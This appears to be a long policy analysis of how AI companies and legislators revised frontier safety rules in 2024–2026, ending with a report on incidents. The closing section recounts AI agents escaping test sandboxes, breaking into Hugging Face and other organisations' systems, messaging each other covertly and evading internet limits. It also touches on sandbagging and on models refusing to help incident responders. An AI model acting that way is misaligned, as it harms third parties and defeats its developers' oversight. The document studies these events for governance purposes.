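Another threshold in version 2.2 applied to models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Once a model crossed it, the company had to present an affirmative case, setting out the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and how the company had reduced them. An affirmative case is a kind of safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

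Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a much higher one. AI now reaches the threshold if it can compress two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic no longer promises an affirmative case at either threshold, though the Risk Reports may contain some of the same analysis.

The largest change was the end of the implied pause. Version 3.0 separates the safeguards Anthropic will maintain whatever its rivals do, such as its ASL-3 protections, from those it thinks the whole industry would need to keep the risk low, including protecting model weights from theft by governments. Anthropic will adopt these stronger measures if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. The old policy started from a higher level of protection, which Anthropic could lower if rivals lagged behind.

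In return, Anthropic promised to publish more. In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, it assesses the overall danger from its models, including unreleased ones that pose significant extra risk, and explains why it decided to go ahead. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists its goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The goals are public but not binding, and Anthropic will grade its own progress on them.

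Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the new version. The first was that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but a company can't persuade many people if it isn't sure whether it has crossed one.

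Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly, with the United States giving priority to competitiveness and growth. It argued that no company could provide the strongest safeguards alone, citing a report by the research institute RAND that calls security meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to meet them easily, but said this would have defeated their purpose.

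These reasons support different conclusions. Ambiguous tests justify rewriting a threshold, or acting before anyone is sure, as Anthropic did with ASL-3, but they don't justify dropping the promise to wait. Slow governments and impossible safeguards are reasons to doubt that waiting would achieve much, but neither makes the models safer. The case for the change therefore depends on the claim that a pause by Anthropic alone would leave the world no better off.

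### What happened next

Anthropic may soon be close to the new threshold. In an October 2026 assessment, METR found that benchmark progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed, although METR used a later baseline than the policy does. The Financial Times reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of the policy shortly before its stock market listing, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary.

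The Roadmap has had mixed results. In April, less than six weeks after publishing it, Anthropic announced that it had met its goal of launching ambitious security research projects. That goal required only launching the projects, and Anthropic replaced it with more detailed ones. A later success was more substantial. Anthropic had set itself the goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them, and had only moderate confidence that it would succeed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October, though Anthropic judged its own success, by comparing its automated system with five months of outside results.

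The Risk Reports are detailed. The contents pages of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, list eight claims about models with misaligned goals, including that they are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and ways the argument could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Outside review is compulsory only if both the model could dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in sensitive fields and Anthropic has removed a significant part of the report. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, to request a review at other times and to approve the reviewers.

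Anthropic now doubts that safeguards for individual models are enough. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the October Roadmap includes a plan for policies on the pace of AI research. A company can use a threshold to determine what safeguards a particular model needs, but not whether the next model will arrive before those safeguards are ready.

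### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Karnofsky agrees that moving away from the implied pause was the biggest change in version 3.0. He says the main aims of such policies were to push companies into building safeguards, try out practices that laws could later require, and create agreement about the risks, and that a voluntary pause was never a main aim. He wishes the original policy hadn't given such a strong impression that Anthropic would pause regardless of what its rivals did.

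He also argues that the old commitments had begun to do harm. Meeting the higher levels in time would have meant pausing, perhaps for years, and he thinks Anthropic would have been wrong to do that alone. A pause by one company might also backfire, since rivals would see an opportunity and the public might think the company was exaggerating. The commitments therefore gave staff an incentive to conclude that a model hadn't reached the threshold, or that the safeguards already met the standard. In his experience, targets change behaviour when they are ambitious but achievable, and distort the assessment of risk when they are unachievable.

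Critics answered that a company has not made a commitment if it can rewrite its promise whenever the promise becomes inconvenient. They had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned, but not to drop its commitment to stop if development became dangerous. Some said that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them the policy would bind the company, and that people had chosen careers on that understanding. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom. Others rejected the distinction between cautious and reckless developers, arguing that a company is no longer cautious if it keeps up by taking the same risks as a reckless one.

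Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but became more positive about it. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and they think the last option was best because the company was being honest about what it would do. They value the Risk Reports, particularly for covering models the company uses internally, and note that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards.

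But they also think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. A company that publishes a report admitting high risk and carries on will attract less attention than one that stops. Other companies may copy the weaker promise without the reports. Anthropic could have made further promises without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for the safety goals or a board vote before it releases the most capable models. And they argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it.

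*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, recounts how the argument continued into the autumn between Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin complained about, among other things, version 3.0 and a separate compliance document that, he said, contains no binding rules on the internal use of models. Amodei answered by listing decisions that had been costly for Anthropic, including strict filtering of biological questions and the delay of its Mythos model.

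Those decisions are evidence that Anthropic is willing to make some sacrifices. So is its later decision, reported by HuffPost Greece, to postpone training its next model from November to January when no incident had forced it to. But outsiders can't rely on restraint that the company may choose not to repeat. Karnofsky is right that an unrealistic promise can corrupt the measurements it depends on, but so are the critics who say that the old promise put Anthropic's reputation at stake when competition would be fiercest, and that goals the company sets and grades for itself are not a substitute.

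### OpenAI's framework and the pull of competition

OpenAI's April 2025 revision also tightened some requirements and loosened others. It defined the two thresholds more clearly and required a report on how well the safeguards work. But it moved persuasion from the framework to the company's other rules, and placed several dangers in a research category without thresholds of their own, including "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on tests.

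The revision also included an escape clause. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledge that it was relaxing them, and judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions are more demanding than the clause in version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, although OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met them.

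Clauses like these make each company's safeguards depend partly on its least careful rival. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could lower standards across the industry. As a hypothetical example, suppose every company may release a model that adds no more than 10% to the danger from existing models. Ten releases that each add the full 10% would raise the total danger to 1.1^10, or about 2.6 times its original level, without any company exceeding its limit.

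Competition can also raise standards. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic promises to make a serious effort to match any rival whose safeguards are clearly better, if the cost is similar. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both adopted frameworks within months of Anthropic's first. But safeguards are easiest to copy when they are cheap. The stronger security that Anthropic moved to its list for the whole industry is expensive, and each company has a reason to wait for the others.

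In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Most of the framework dated from 2023 and, according to Constantin, OpenAI thought it no longer suited the systems it was building. Before finishing the rewrite, OpenAI had already made the costly new monitoring compulsory for a whole stage of training its most capable models.

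The company had meanwhile dissolved the team that assessed extreme risks. *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), a Russian report that draws on the Financial Times, says this happened in late July and that other teams took over the work. Spreading safety work around a company can put it closer to the engineers who need it, but it also leaves no separate group with extreme risk as its only job.

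OpenAI was still using the 2025 thresholds when it released Astra in September, and no rewritten framework seems to have appeared by mid-November. That month it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which arranges its safeguards by stage. During research OpenAI keeps models in closed environments, during internal use it tests their alignment and monitors them closely, and on release it adds protection against misuse. This approach suits the events of 2026 better than a rule that begins at release, because the model that broke into Hugging Face had not been released. A company can also keep every model in a closed environment without first working out which ones are dangerous.

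### Telling learning from loosening

Adaptive governance depends on revision, so a policy change alone does not show that a company did anything wrong. Rules left unrevised since 2023 would still be designed for chatbots. But any company that weakens a rule can describe the change as learning. To judge whether it was, it helps to ask whether new evidence triggered the change, whether the company announced it before it took effect, whether outsiders reviewed it, and whether it lowered protection.

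| | Anthropic's version 2.2 | Anthropic's version 3.0 | OpenAI's monitoring rule of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered by evidence? | Anthropic's summary cites none | Partly | Yes |
| Announced beforehand? | No | No | No |
| Reviewed by outsiders? | None named | None named | None named |
| Lowered protection? | Yes, against insiders | Not at once, but it weakened future safeguards | No, raised it |

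OpenAI's rule is the easiest to classify. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company said the Astra results and the Hugging Face break-in had made stronger safeguards more urgent. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), it also told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Even if the break-in played no part, the Astra results were new evidence of danger. The lack of notice or outside review matters little because a company that finds a serious gap in its safeguards should close it first and consult afterwards.

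Version 2.2 is the smallest of these changes but also the worst. Anthropic expanded the group of insiders that its security standard doesn't have to protect against in the same month the standard took effect, and didn't explain in its public summary what it had learned about insiders. It may have found that no company could meet the old wording. If so, it could have said that it was accepting the remaining danger, which would have made that danger a residual risk in the proper sense.

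Version 3.0 is harder to judge. Anthropic had more than two years of experience and explained at length what had gone wrong. But most of that evidence was about what was practical, and none of it showed that models had become less dangerous. The company published the new policy on the day it took effect, so people who had relied on the promise to pause had no chance to argue for keeping it. Judged this way, the revision both applied what Anthropic had learned about the policy and weakened that promise.

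Speed is more important than procedure when a change raises protection, but the other three questions matter a great deal when a change lowers it. A company could prepare for those questions by publishing the proposed change and its evidence two months ahead, and by paying an outside reviewer to publish an opinion. This would take some time, but a company is rarely in an emergency that only weaker safeguards can solve.

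The last question is also harder to answer than it seems. Anthropic said that testing every six months would give better results than testing every three, and it might have been right. Reducing protection can even be the right response to experience, for instance if a classifier turns away thousands of biology students and has never stopped an attack. Evidence and outside review allow people to recognise those cases.

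### Getting used to danger

Competition explains much of this history, but "normalisation of deviance" may explain some of it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. After several early flights, engineers found that hot gas had damaged the rubber seals meant to contain it in the booster rockets. The design didn't allow for this, but the shuttle came home safely each time, so engineers and managers came to regard some damage as acceptable. Then, on an unusually cold morning, a seal failed and seven astronauts died. In Vaughan's account, people had moved the standard a little at a time, with an explanation at every step, and hadn't knowingly broken the rules.

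Parts of Anthropic's record resemble this. In 2024 the company found that it had missed some of its own requirements, judged each lapse to be of minimal risk, and adjusted several of the rules to fit. By 2026 new models normally passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, a result that would once have been alarming. Each judgement may have been correct, but most of the judgements that a damaged seal would hold were also correct, and the lack of a disaster made the next such judgement easier to make.

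The idea fits version 3.0 less well. People who have got used to a danger stop noticing it, but Anthropic publicly described the safeguards it thought the industry lacked and concluded that it couldn't close the gap alone. Outsiders can help against gradual drift because they haven't got used to the changes and can notice that the standard has moved. They can't do much for a company that already knows the risk is too high but is afraid of losing to its rivals, because that problem requires rules that bind the rivals too.

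OpenAI made its rules stricter after the Hugging Face break-in, so it did not grow used to danger in that case either. But the break-in was hard to ignore. A company is more likely to grow used to danger after small failures, such as a test that finishes late or an agent that goes where it shouldn't and does no damage.

OpenAI's safety advisers make recommendations, but the leadership decides. Engineers at the company that made Challenger's boosters were in a similar position, with no power to stop the launch. The night before, they advised against flying in the cold, but their managers overruled them after NASA objected. Anthropic has gone slightly further than OpenAI. If it wants to proceed partly on the grounds that its model adds little to the danger from other companies' models, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report.

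## Laws written to be revised

A law can bind every developer, which no company can do with its own policy. But legislatures are slow, and a statute that names a particular test or number may be out of date before it takes effect. Lawmakers have therefore looked for ways to let officials, or the companies themselves, change the rules without a new statute. The main ways are delegated powers, scheduled reviews, sandboxes and approval of changes in advance.

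### Letting officials change the number

Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have extra duties above a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can change this threshold through a delegated act, a regulation it writes itself within limits set by the statute. The change becomes law unless the European Parliament or the national governments object within three months, which they can extend to six. The Commission can also add to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which already includes sorting job applications, and must review the list every year.

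The Code of Practice for general-purpose models is easier to revise because it isn't part of the AI Act. The Commission's AI Office can organise a new draft without a vote in Parliament. But the first version took about ten months to write, and a developer that dislikes a new version can refuse to sign it and try to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

Changing the threshold still takes time. Officials have to notice the problem and draft the change before the objection period begins, and AI can advance a lot in six months.

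### Reviews on a fixed date

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on the companies. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), these larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it at least once a year. A company has to explain how it manages the risks, if it does, but an analysis for the California State Assembly notes that the bill sets no particular standards for these documents.

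SB 53 thus makes the voluntary frameworks compulsory but leaves companies free to rewrite them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, works much the same way. Its text, published by the New York State Senate, gives a large developer 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and a justification. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework would have met this requirement easily, since the company published it with its reasons on the day it took effect. The act does not require advance notice or outside review of the change.

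New York's attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own framework. This improves on the voluntary system by making promises more expensive to break, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

California also requires its Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether and how to update the definitions that determine who has to comply (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025). If the department decides that 10²⁶ is the wrong threshold, the legislature still has to pass a bill to change it. McCray and colleagues couldn't confirm that other agencies had kept similar promises, so it will be worth checking whether the first recommendations arrive on time.

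### Supervised trials

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial of a new product, often with some rules temporarily relaxed. (It is unrelated to the closed computing environments in which developers test models.) The company can try its product, and the regulator can see how it works before writing general rules. In the EU, a company that follows the regulator's guidance in good faith during such a trial doesn't face fines for breaking the AI Act, but it remains liable for any harm to other people.

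Utah has moved quickly with this approach. In July 2024 it opened an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily relax rules for companies that agree to supervision. The office made mental health its first subject. By March 2025 the state had a law requiring mental health chatbots to tell users that they are not human and banning operators from selling users' personal health information. This took less than nine months, though in a narrow field where legislators could understand the product and its likely harms.

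A sandbox is a practical version of the limited tests that Guerreiro and colleagues modelled. It works for harms that a regulator can see and stop, such as a chatbot giving a hundred people poor advice, but it misses the same kinds of harm as other small trials.

### Approving changes before anyone makes them

Medical software that learns from new scans can improve after it goes on sale, but American manufacturers normally need a new review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for each significant change. The FDA's alternative is the predetermined change control plan. According to Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) in *Update Opacity*, the plan lists the changes the manufacturer expects to make and sets out a protocol for making them while keeping the product safe and effective. The manufacturer also monitors how the software performs in use. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer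 can make the listed changes without another review.

In February 2020 the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, which helps medical staff take usable ultrasound pictures of the heart, along with a plan for changes the manufacturer could make without a new review. A hypothetical plan for software that looks for strokes in brain scans might let the manufacturer retrain it on scans from new hospitals, as long as each version finds at least 95% of the strokes in a separate set of test scans. The manufacturer would still need a new review before offering the software for use on children.

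Changes on the list no longer require waiting for a regulator, but the system itself took more than five years to create. The FDA published its first discussion paper in April 2019, Congress gave the agency explicit authority in December 2022, and the final guidance appeared in December 2024.

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. A provider needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but not after a change foreseen in the original assessment. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that even a permitted change can cause problems, because a doctor who has learned when to trust a program may rely on it in the wrong cases after an update. Announcing every update would make the important ones easy to miss, so they propose telling users only about changes that pass a set threshold.

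Approving changes in advance depends on knowing which changes to expect and how to tell whether they worked. That is reasonable for a program with one job, but a new frontier model may have abilities that nobody anticipated. Regulators could still approve narrower changes in advance, such as regular retraining of the classifiers that block dangerous requests.

### How fast these devices have moved

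| Device | Example | Speed so far |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated power | The EU's 10²⁵ figure | Three to six months for objections, after drafting |
| Scheduled review | California's definitions | First recommendations due a year after the law took effect, then a new statute |
| Sandbox | Mental health chatbots in Utah | Under nine months from opening the office to a law |
| Approval in advance | FDA change control plans | No wait for listed changes, but more than five years to final guidance |

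Ordinary legislation has sometimes been just as quick. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed a replacement closer to California's law. New York was able to rewrite its law in about three months, nine months before it was due to take effect, because the governor and the legislature had already agreed on what to do.

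### The EU's timetable and the delay of 2026

The EU also used ordinary legislation to revise its Act, in the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act |
| December 2023 | Parliament and national governments agree on a text |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | First bans apply |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin |
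| November 2025 | Commission proposes the Omnibus |
| 27 July 2026 | Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission gains enforcement powers over general-purpose models |
| December 2027 | New start date for duties on high-risk uses |
| August 2028 | New start date for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

More than five years passed between the proposal for the EU's AI Act and the date when the Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models. But a faster process might have produced a worse law. The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for these models. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, while legislators were still negotiating, and they added such rules to the final law.

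The Omnibus took only eight months and entered into force six days before the main high-risk duties were due to begin. It postponed those duties by 16 months for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and by a year for AI in products such as machinery. The powers over general-purpose models began on schedule, so the delay barely changed the rules for frontier developers.

One can read the delay as a sensible response to evidence. Companies were supposed to show compliance by following detailed technical standards, but the standards bodies were running late. Several countries had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules. If the rules had applied on time, companies would have had to meet requirements before the standards explaining them were finished, and regulators who had barely started work would have had to judge whether they complied.

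But the delay also looks like a response to pressure. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, asked for a two-year pause. The American government was also hostile to European technology rules. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause, but four months later the Commission proposed the delay, although nothing had shown in the meantime that hiring software was less likely to discriminate.

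Both readings are partly right. The evidence concerned whether regulators and companies were ready, not how dangerous the systems were, and it justified some delay. The procedure was also better than the one Anthropic followed for version 3.0, since the EU published its proposal months ahead and elected politicians voted on it. The weakest part is the choice of fixed dates. The Commission had proposed that the duties begin a set time after the standards were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. Legislators preferred fixed dates, which are easier to plan for. If the standards are finished early, people affected by these systems will still have to wait for the duties to begin, and if the standards are late again, companies can make the same argument for another delay.

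The Omnibus tightened some rules too. It added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.

### Why the laws count computing operations

California and New York both define a frontier model by the same threshold as the revoked American executive order, 10²⁶ computing operations. Legislators had good reasons to use computing power. A developer can estimate it before training starts, but can test ability only once the model exists. Computing power is also hard for a model to fake. Because so much computing is expensive, the threshold spares universities and small firms from rules meant for a few large companies.

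New York's text counts the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. This closes one loophole, because developers now get much of a model's ability from these later stages. The text doesn't count the computing a model uses to reason while it answers, which is the gap Caputo describes.

Another gap comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. This can give the new model some of the other's abilities without the developer having to repeat all the work behind them. In July 2026 senior American officials accused Chinese companies, including the developer of Kimi K3, of copying American models this way. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* notes that nobody outside the company knows how much of Kimi's ability came from distillation. The RAISE Act that Hochul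 signed in 2025 covered some distilled models even if their own training fell below the threshold, but its replacement has no such clause.

A fixed computing threshold also becomes outdated in two ways. Suppose that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third every year. In three years, a developer could match a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today with about 4 × 10²⁴, which is below even the European threshold. If the computing used for the largest models also keeps doubling every six months, it will be 64 times as high by then, and companies far behind the leaders will be passing 10²⁶. A threshold of 10²⁶ would then miss some models with today's dangerous abilities and cover others that are far from the frontier.

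Changing a threshold's value can fix only one of these problems at a time. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and advise governments to be ready to change what a threshold measures as well as its value. A regulator could decide which developers must test their models based on computing power, then set the required safeguards based on the test results.

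Under the revenue threshold, a young company with billions of dollars from investors but nothing to sell yet could also train a very capable model without having to publish a safety framework in either state.

### New York and Illinois at the end of 2026

New York has spent the autumn preparing to enforce its law. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that on 10 November the state opened the portal where large developers must register by 1 January. The governor also opened a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help review the companies' frameworks. A week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

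Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. But the definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if somebody is hurt or killed. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The OpenAI model that left its sandbox to post on GitHub hurt nobody, so a similar episode might never be reported to the state. The aviation industry learned most from near misses, but these rules will largely fail to collect reports of near misses in AI.

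The quarterly reports may fill part of the gap. In them, large developers must send New York a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the models they use internally, so reporting can begin before a model is released. The summaries are confidential, and the public will see only combined, anonymous information about incidents, in a yearly report starting in 2028. That report can also include recommended changes to the law.

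New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules to carry out the law "as needed", according to DWT. California's regulator lacks this power. The New York department could, for instance, explain what a report must contain, but the 10²⁶ figure is in the statute, so changing it would probably take a legislative vote. New York's penalties are modest, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Under the EU's Act, a company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to 3% of it, or $600 million.

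Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, resembles the other two laws but also requires an outside audit of each company's compliance. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, writes that the yearly audits begin in 2028. The terms of the law don't seem to have changed since October. An auditor can establish whether a company did what it promised, which outsiders can't reliably do now. But a company that made a weak promise can keep it, pass the audit and still be running a serious risk.

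### Federal proposals and an unpublished framework

Congress has not passed a comparable law. The Frontier Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, would divide developers into three tiers by size. All would have to report serious incidents, larger ones would have to pay for yearly audits, and the largest would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, internal use or release of a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. No state law described here gives officials this power.

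The original bill would also have blocked state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Transformer reports that several analysts saw a problem with the timing, because the state rules would lapse before the federal ones were ready.

That may now change. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Lori Trahan, the bill's leading Democratic sponsor, is reworking it. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict, widen incident reporting, and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hasn't agreed to the changes. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, it will have to start again.

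The White House has preferred voluntary arrangements. In June President Trump asked companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and officials finished a framework for testing them by the beginning of August. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the administration wouldn't disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* adds that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say whether a company took part. OpenAI has said it submitted Astra. No public version of the framework seems to have appeared by early December.

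Some tests should arguably stay secret, since a developer that knows the exact questions can train its model to pass them. That doesn't explain why the public can't know which dangers the government tests for or what happens when a model fails. The secrecy may also help big companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that the large developers have read the rules, while most open-source developers had no part in the preview.

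The federal centre that does the testing has grown weaker. In November the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) described it as having a budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent director. It had also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. That might bring the centre more money and attention, but it would also make it easier for politicians to soften findings they disliked.

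Six companies have also signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls and audits. It had few deadlines until a meeting on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January. Outsiders can check whether the companies meet these deadlines, though the companies will write the standards.

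### What flexibility costs

A company that needs two years to build a product has to guess which rules will apply when the product is finished. A large company can hire lawyers to follow every revision, but a small one may avoid the market. New York's amendments made its law more specific, as Hochul wanted, but the regulator can add rules "as needed," so companies still can't be sure what the law will require in 2028.

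Flexible rules can also weaken accountability. Voters can remove a legislator who weakens a safety law but not an official who changes a figure in an annex, and they may never hear about the change. Companies follow such details closely because they have money at stake. If the officials who can revise a rule listen mainly to companies, the rule is likely to get looser over time.

The usual argument against fixed rules is that they become obsolete, and the history of the AI Act supports it. If the Act had passed as proposed in 2021, it would have been clear and stable, but it would have had no rules specifically for general-purpose models. An obsolete rule also provides little accountability, because legislators can cite it as proof that they acted and companies can comply with it in full while the danger comes from something it doesn't cover.

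A rule can be flexible and still give people certainty. The manufacturer of the stroke software knows exactly which changes it can make and what test each version has to pass, so it can plan for years even though the product keeps changing. The White House framework gives outsiders no such certainty, because officials can alter it whenever they like and nobody else can tell that they have. People need to know in advance who can change a rule, on what evidence and with how much notice, even if they can't know what the rule will be.

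Legislators could also make rules easier to tighten than to loosen, for the same reasons that apply to company policies. A regulator might be able to impose a stricter safeguard immediately, but it would lapse after six months unless the legislature confirmed it. Relaxing a safeguard would require published evidence and a comment period. Some needless rules would last longer as a result, and a regulator that panicked could delay a useful product for six months, but those mistakes are easier to correct than a dangerous release.

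## What the incidents of 2026 showed about detection and response

Even a regulator that can tighten a rule overnight must first find out that something has gone wrong. In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and into other organisations' computers. Enough dates are public to work out how long the companies took to notice and respond.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a test of hacking ability. Anthropic then found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during similar tests. In September, a model in training at OpenAI got around limits on its internet access and reached an outside chatbot.

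| | Hugging Face breach | Anthropic's three breaches | OpenAI's September escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happened | 11–13 July | Between April and July | 20 September |
| Developer noticed | 19 July | After 21 July | While it was happening |
| Public learned | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | 30 July | Within a week |
| Safeguards changed | Emergency measures on 20 July, stricter rules by 18 August | Hacking tests halted in late July | Training resumed offline on 1 October |
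| Lag before noticing | 8 days | Up to 4 months | Hours at most |
| Lag before the developer's disclosure | 10 days | Up to 4 months | Up to 7 days |
| Lag before changed safeguards | 9 days, then 38 | Up to 4 months | 11 days |

The lags run from the start of each incident. The July dates come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August. The range for Anthropic's breaches comes from OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary. The lag would be four months, the upper limit, if the earliest breach happened at the start of April.

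### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The eight days understate how long OpenAI took, because its staff had seen signs of trouble since May. On 26 May an internal team noticed that agents in separate environments were leaving one another messages in a shared system, and that some had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alarm went off. The staff on call traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July another alarm led them to discover that agents had taken control of the shared system. They took it offline, changed several safeguards and resumed the tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

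OpenAI contained the activity on 20 July, 55 days after the first sighting. OpenAI writes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The leaders in charge of incidents hadn't grasped that the agents were communicating, although others in the company had seen it. For an alarm to lead to a timely response, the person who sees it has to recognise what it means and get it to somebody who can stop the work.

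The repairs of early July also changed the shared system but not the model. OpenAI had trained some of the agents during the weeks when they could leave messages, and after the repairs the agents found another way to leave them. A plausible explanation is that training had taught them the habit, though the report doesn't prove it. If so, a fault that nobody corrected in May had become part of the model by July.

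OpenAI says the protections in its commercial products would have flagged the agents' activity as unsafe, but it had switched them off for the tests to measure the models' full capabilities. Safeguards can cause a test to underestimate a model, but removing them means the test environment alone must contain a dangerous model.

The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that they read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI, including credentials for one of its security monitoring tools. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

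Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. According to the timeline reproduced in Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask about the attack. Four days later it asked for help cancelling some exposed Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised the two companies were investigating the same incident.

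AI safeguards that slow down criminals can also hinder the people responding to an attack, as Anthropic's did in this case. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face asked two of Anthropic's models to analyse the attack logs, and both refused because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead used a Chinese model that anyone can download.

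### What Anthropic found when it looked

Anthropic discovered its models' breaches only because OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted it to check. Defense One (2026) reports that Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs going back to April and found three in which a model had broken into a real organisation. According to CyberScoop, two of the three organisations hadn't noticed the intrusions until Anthropic told them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) encouraged other developers to review their own test runs.

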